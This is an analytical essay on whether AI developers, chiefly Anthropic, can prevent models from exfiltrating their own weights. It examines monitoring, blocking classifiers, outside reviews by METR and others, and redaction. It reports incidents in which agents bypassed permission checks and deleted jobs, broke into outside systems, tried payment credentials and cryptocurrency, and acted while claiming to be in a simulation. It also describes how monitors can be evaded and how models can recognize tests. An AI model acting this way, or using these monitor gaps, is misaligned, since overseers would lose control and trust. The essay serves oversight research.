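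Catching a second exfiltration attempt does not recover weights copied in the first. Anthropic therefore limits its claim about offline monitoring, calling it a significant defense against "the threats that we can recover from".

Offline monitoring can still help if the copying is slow enough. If a bandwidth limit makes the copy take 18 days, a reviewer who reads the flag on the third day can stop it before most of the weights have left. A developer that counts offline monitoring as a defense against exfiltration should therefore show that it usually responds to an action in much less than the shortest time in which its smallest dangerous model could be copied. In April, Anthropic gave weekly totals for its reviews but not how long they took.

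Monitoring may also catch preparation, such as an agent asking for access its task does not require. But a developer can't count on this, because an agent that already has the access it needs to exfiltrate the weights may have little to prepare.

Preventing exfiltration therefore depends mainly on controls that act before the data leaves. By the end of August, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an agent there can send data out only through an approved route. It had also built a classifier that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

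Anthropic uses this classifier in evaluations and a modified version in some higher-risk training. For ordinary internal work, it confines the most autonomous agents to sandboxes or has other classifiers check their actions. A risk report should state which of these arrangements applies to agents near the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluation work.

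Blocking is harder to do well than offline review because each false alarm interrupts someone's work. If a monitor wrongly blocked 1 percent of actions, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 87 percent chance of at least one interruption, and staff would soon want to turn the monitor off. A developer can avoid most of these interruptions by blocking only a few kinds of action, such as reading weights or opening a new outbound connection, and leaving the rest to offline review. Few agents have a good reason to do either, so even a strict rule would seldom interrupt legitimate work.

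Another difficulty with blocking during training is that a model may learn to avoid the monitor while still misbehaving if it loses reward each time the monitor stops it. Anthropic says it modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive.

### How far detection depends on visible reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before a difficult action, and Anthropic's monitors read it. This helps because the same command can be innocent or harmful depending on its purpose. An agent that copies a large file might be making a backup the engineer wanted, and its reasoning often makes that clear.

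In the pilot report, Anthropic counted on Opus 4 to reveal complex plans in writing, but did not expect its written reasoning to include everything that influenced it. Tests had found that the reasoning was not consistently faithful. Anthropic's training had probably made this worse by putting some pressure on the model not to reveal harmful information in its reasoning. The company said it had moved away from this kind of training with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

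Such pressure has been hard to avoid. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it is actually doing. Anthropic has since added technical measures to make such accidents less likely.

Some of April's results suggest that the monitors do not depend on a model stating its intent. On SHADE-Arena, the monitor that reads prompts and output caught 94 percent of attempts when the agent wrote no extended reasoning, compared with 97 percent when it did. The output-only monitor still caught 97 percent after researchers removed direct discussion of the hidden goal. But these results come from one set of artificial tasks, and they don't show how well the monitors would catch a model that was good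 at making its actions look innocent.

The monitors' coverage depends more on visible reasoning than their accuracy does. In the August table, only the monitor that reads output with written reasoning covers all of any category. If that reasoning became uninformative, Anthropic would have to rely more on the monitor that also reads prompts, which samples at most a quarter of significant actions. Anthropic could raise that rate, but reading long prompts takes more computing power.

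*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

The first claim in Anthropic's August case on misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi agrees that the claim is probably true for now, but is skeptical of the evidence, which comes from evaluations that a covert model might recognize, and also worries about a model that could infer when nobody was reading its reasoning.

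Self-exfiltration is less exposed to this problem than most other pathways, because security tools don't need the model's reasoning to record the opening and sending of large files. A developer should therefore base its monitoring for exfiltration mainly on file access and network traffic, and use written reasoning as extra evidence. It should also repeat its monitor tests with all the reasoning removed and publish both sets of results, so that readers can see how well the monitors would detect attempts if the reasoning stopped being useful.

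## Checking the argument and knowing when it no longer holds

Most of the public evidence about Anthropic's weight security comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can check this evidence by reading reviews by people who saw more than the public did, and by comparing the company's assumptions with what has gone wrong since. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has written most of the reviews.

### What METR saw and disputed

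METR began reviewing the pilot report about ten weeks before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted text, a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it used to place Opus 4 below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. It then tried to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview before publication, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

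The list exposed a mistake that nobody could have found by reading the report alone. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. The mistake matters for exfiltration because Anthropic was counting on Opus 4 to reveal any complex plan in writing.

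METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main doubt was whether Opus 4 would need to write down simple misaligned reasoning, since training might have taught it to recognize a test, or avoid mentioning a bad goal, without reasoning in words. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

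For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, METR again read the report's full text and asked more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall verdict but found significant problems in the reasoning. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 might recognize artificial scenarios and behave better in them.

METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely and two had called it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

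Uncertainty about the upper limit of a model's abilities weakens any argument that the model couldn't plan an escape or run a copy of itself. METR also had a more direct reason for concern from preliminary tests, in which Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could as well.

### What weeks of public use can show

METR said it was more confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

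Uneventful conversations with customers are useful evidence about the model's general behavior but weak evidence about self-exfiltration. A customer's agent normally works on the customer's systems, where it has no chance to copy its own weights. Even a million of these conversations might not include one such opportunity.

The absence of known incidents also doesn't mean that none occurred. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened before the model's release. But when METR finished its review, Anthropic's transcripts contained an unread record of this serious incident.

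METR had anticipated this kind of problem. In its review of the pilot, it advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that any claim to have found none would be more convincing.

### What METR said about exfiltration

In both reviews, METR agreed that self-exfiltration added little to the expected risk of catastrophe. It rated Anthropic's reasoning and information on this pathway as "sufficient", its best rating.

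METR agreed that the pathway contributed little catastrophic risk, but that does not mean it judged the weights secure. Neither review describes a test of the bandwidth limits or of two-party control. The reviews also covered older models, and Anthropic has since lowered its monitoring rating for this pathway to weak, so METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 is little evidence about Mythos 5.

The Opus 4.6 review is also somewhat inconsistent. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and sabotage within governments, because Anthropic's arguments on these relied on alignment tests that METR had criticized. Anthropic's argument about self-exfiltration relied partly on the same tests, but METR agreed with it fully. Perhaps METR thought escape was difficult enough that the model's goals mattered less. If so, METR would have less reason to agree as models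 improved.

In the first version of that review, METR raised a minor objection about the weights. Anthropic had said that the weights were protected from some kinds of insider, and that it didn't expect to give Opus 4.6 more access than a single insider has unless it added safeguards. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that Claude could presumably look for weaknesses in far more places than any one employee could.

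METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its report, but the point still seems right. If 1,000 agents work under 1,000 employees' accounts, each agent has only one employee's permissions, but together they can search everything that any of those employees can reach.

### Reviews of the later reports

Redwood Research, from outside METR, also criticized the April update on Mythos Preview. It questioned Anthropic's claim that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that consistently pursued goals its developer didn't intend. Redwood did not consider the weakness critical yet, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

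The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its agents wider internal access, but the most concerning behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

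This is good advice for protecting weights, because a new model may start working inside the company before its developer has the most informative evidence about it. The developer could keep the new model's agents away from systems that hold weights until it has observed several weeks of internal use.

Anthropic has sometimes changed its reports after criticism. METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of the February company-wide report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for them.

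The outside review of the August report's misalignment section, which covers exfiltration, was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

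Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. The Next Web reports that Claude spent 24 minutes checking for omissions and excessive redaction. thezvi notes that Claude raised a reasonable concern that a company that knows what it will measure may improve the measurements more than the model. But Claude is also the subject of the report, so its review can't replace an independent one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review when the report came out.

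### What redaction hides

Redactions in the early reports were small. In the pilot, they covered topics such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. Anthropic (2025) showed the full text to its own Stress-Testing Team, to its technical employees more broadly and to METR. Letting so many employees read it was a useful check, because they could notice if a description didn't match their own work.

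Anthropic redacted five passages of the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the public safety label would have been more accurate if it had also mentioned operational security, so that passage may well be the redacted one on two-party control. METR considered all five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside. The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions.

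That finding applies to the risk as a whole. A redacted exception to two-party control might barely change the estimate of total sabotage risk but matter a great deal to someone assessing weight security.

Anthropic redacted much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

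METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently. METR's assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it doesn't show that the company now withholds more about its weights. The six redacted caveats in the August list of weight controls are better evidence of that.

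Some of this secrecy protects the public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A reviewer with full access could still answer the reader's main question without helping an attacker, for example by confirming that none of the redacted weaknesses affects agents that can request access to weights.

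How much weight to give such a statement depends on what the reviewer saw and whether the developer could block publication. METR's terms have varied:

| METR's review | Evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Full report, internal evidence, written answers, interviews | Reviewed it for confidential information and made no changes |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report, internal review, written answers | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
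| August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
| August report on automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

A developer's veto can bias what the public reads, since a harsh review might never appear. Anthropic reduced this risk for Opus 4.6 by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. In future, METR wants developers to be able to redact reviews but not to have a general veto.

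Reviewers can also say whether redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know that they are relying on its judgment of which redactions matter.

### When to reopen the assessment

Anthropic has said it would reconsider an assessment if, for example, a model's reasoning improved markedly or a model was used in a setting where few staff could see what it was doing.

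The pilot's conclusion also depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR objected. The condition is mainly about sabotage inside other companies, but it would also matter for exfiltration if one of them held a copy of the weights.

Mythos Preview clearly met the capability condition, and Anthropic wrote a new assessment. It is less clear whether Model 2, the company's more capable internal model, met it. Anthropic describes Model 2 as a smaller advance than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, equal to about a month of progress. But on the test built from Anthropic's own technical problems, it beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points.

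Whether that counts as a marked gain depends on the test. Anthropic included Model 2 in its August report, so the ambiguity did little harm this time. The company could avoid it in future by naming in advance the tests and the scores that would trigger a new assessment. METR similarly complained that in the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic made few predictions that a test could disprove and didn't say how much misaligned behavior would contradict its claim about the model's goals.

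The visibility condition has also been met, at least briefly. One employee's unlogged agents were enough to leave almost nobody able to see what the models were doing. This can happen without a manager's approval, so a developer needs to check for it regularly. It could start by counting the agents that run outside its logs.

Developers can also change the conditions, as Anthropic did in August when it updated its threshold for automated AI research. thezvi thought the new wording was fine but argued that developers should be much more reluctant to loosen their rules when a model is close to triggering them. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which shows how much the result can depend on who judges the model. A condition gives outsiders little protection if only the developer can tell whether a model has met it.

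A new assessment may also come too late. One limitation Anthropic listed in the August report is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. For weight exfiltration, a developer could add triggers that don't depend on measuring the model, such as sending weights to a new provider, allowing a new group of agents to request access, or raising a limit on outbound data. Staff know about these changes before they happen, so they can update the assessment first.

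### Agents that no one was monitoring

The assumption that Anthropic monitors every agent with access to a sensitive cluster did not hold when an agent deleted jobs on one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee who started the work had given the agent an open-ended task. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring covered neither the main agent nor the sub-agents.

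Staff discovered the agents because the jobs disappeared. If the same agents had only copied something, nobody might have noticed.

Nothing in the account suggests that the agents touched any weights. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The security team's logs of file access and network traffic might show whether the agents copied anything, which is a good reason to keep those logs separate from the monitoring of AI use.

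Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from bypassing permission checks. In the August report, it said that offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. By August 31, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Readers of the next report should check whether the monitoring covers every agent on clusters that hold weights.

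### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In the April 2026 incident, vendors' contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They got in through a vendor's environment, so controls on Anthropic's public service made no difference. This disproved the assumption that restrictions on customers would also limit who else could use the model.

They did not obtain weights or customer data. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The post does not explain how the company found out.

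The response was fast, but the problem took much longer to detect. Suppose someone had been copying a 2-terabyte model over a connection limited to 10 Mbit/s. Less than 7 gigabytes would have left in 90 minutes, compared with about 1.5 terabytes, or three-quarters of the model, in two weeks. A developer that reports only how quickly it responded after learning of a problem leaves out the detection time, which is more important.

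Another vendor problem lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic lost the evidence that they were off. A later search of the transcripts found no concerning misuse. For weights, the equivalent would be an exception that lifts a bandwidth limit and also turns off its alert.

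### Evaluations connected to the internet

Anthropic assumed that a partner's test environments had no internet access. In August, it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. When that layer failed, no live monitor stopped the models.

Casar (2026) points out that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It found the January incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR to review. In the pilot, too, preparing evidence for an outsider led Anthropic to discover something it had missed.

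None of the four incidents involved theft of Anthropic's weights, but what Mythos 5 did is relevant to whether an escaped model could support itself. Anthropic reported that the model tried to open an email account, which required a phone number. To buy the number, it tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and continued. This partly answers Casar's question about how a model had tried to obtain funds. It also suggests that an inability to pay may be a weaker barrier than it looks, since the model found a way to proceed without money.

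Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. On July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September 9, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward believing they were in a simulation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

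Anthropic's August risk report excludes honest mistakes from its scope, and in July these incidents looked rather like honest mistakes. The company took six weeks to decide that they showed misalignment. If a model copied weights out in similar circumstances, its developer might not know for weeks whether that counted as sabotage.

Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. Its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too. A model could copy real weights while writing that the exercise was fake, and a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning might not flag the copying.

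Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its assurances about safeguards while it withheld the logs. A week later, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks.

The company now expects outside testers to block internet access by default, check that it is blocked before every evaluation, and state which systems are off limits. It also wants them to have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision, before the evaluation starts.

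Isolation would not have been enough if the tester had wanted the model to have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with such access, run by the UK AI Security Institute in July, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. An agent that needs an outside connection therefore needs limits on what it can do through that connection, and it should have no route to the weights.

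### Questions for a reader

These questions apply to the exfiltration section of any developer's report. Declining to publish some of the answers may be reasonable if an independent reviewer has seen the details and says whether they support the claim.

1. Which people and AI agents does the developer claim to protect the weights from, and which does it exclude?
2. Which agents can read weights or request access to them, and do any of them run outside the developer's logs?
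3. How quickly could someone copy the smallest dangerous version of a model from the least protected site?
4. How long did the developer take to notice and stop a transfer in its last realistic test?
5. Does any exception or redacted caveat cover an agent, a group of employees or a cloud provider?
6. Could a single setting turn off both a control and the record that it was off?
7. Has the developer estimated the harm people could do with escaped weights, even if the model could not run itself?
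8. Did outside reviewers test the controls or only read about them, and which models did they cover?
9. What specific result would make the developer withdraw its conclusion, and who decides whether that has happened?
10. What incidents have come to light since the report's cut-off date, and who found them?
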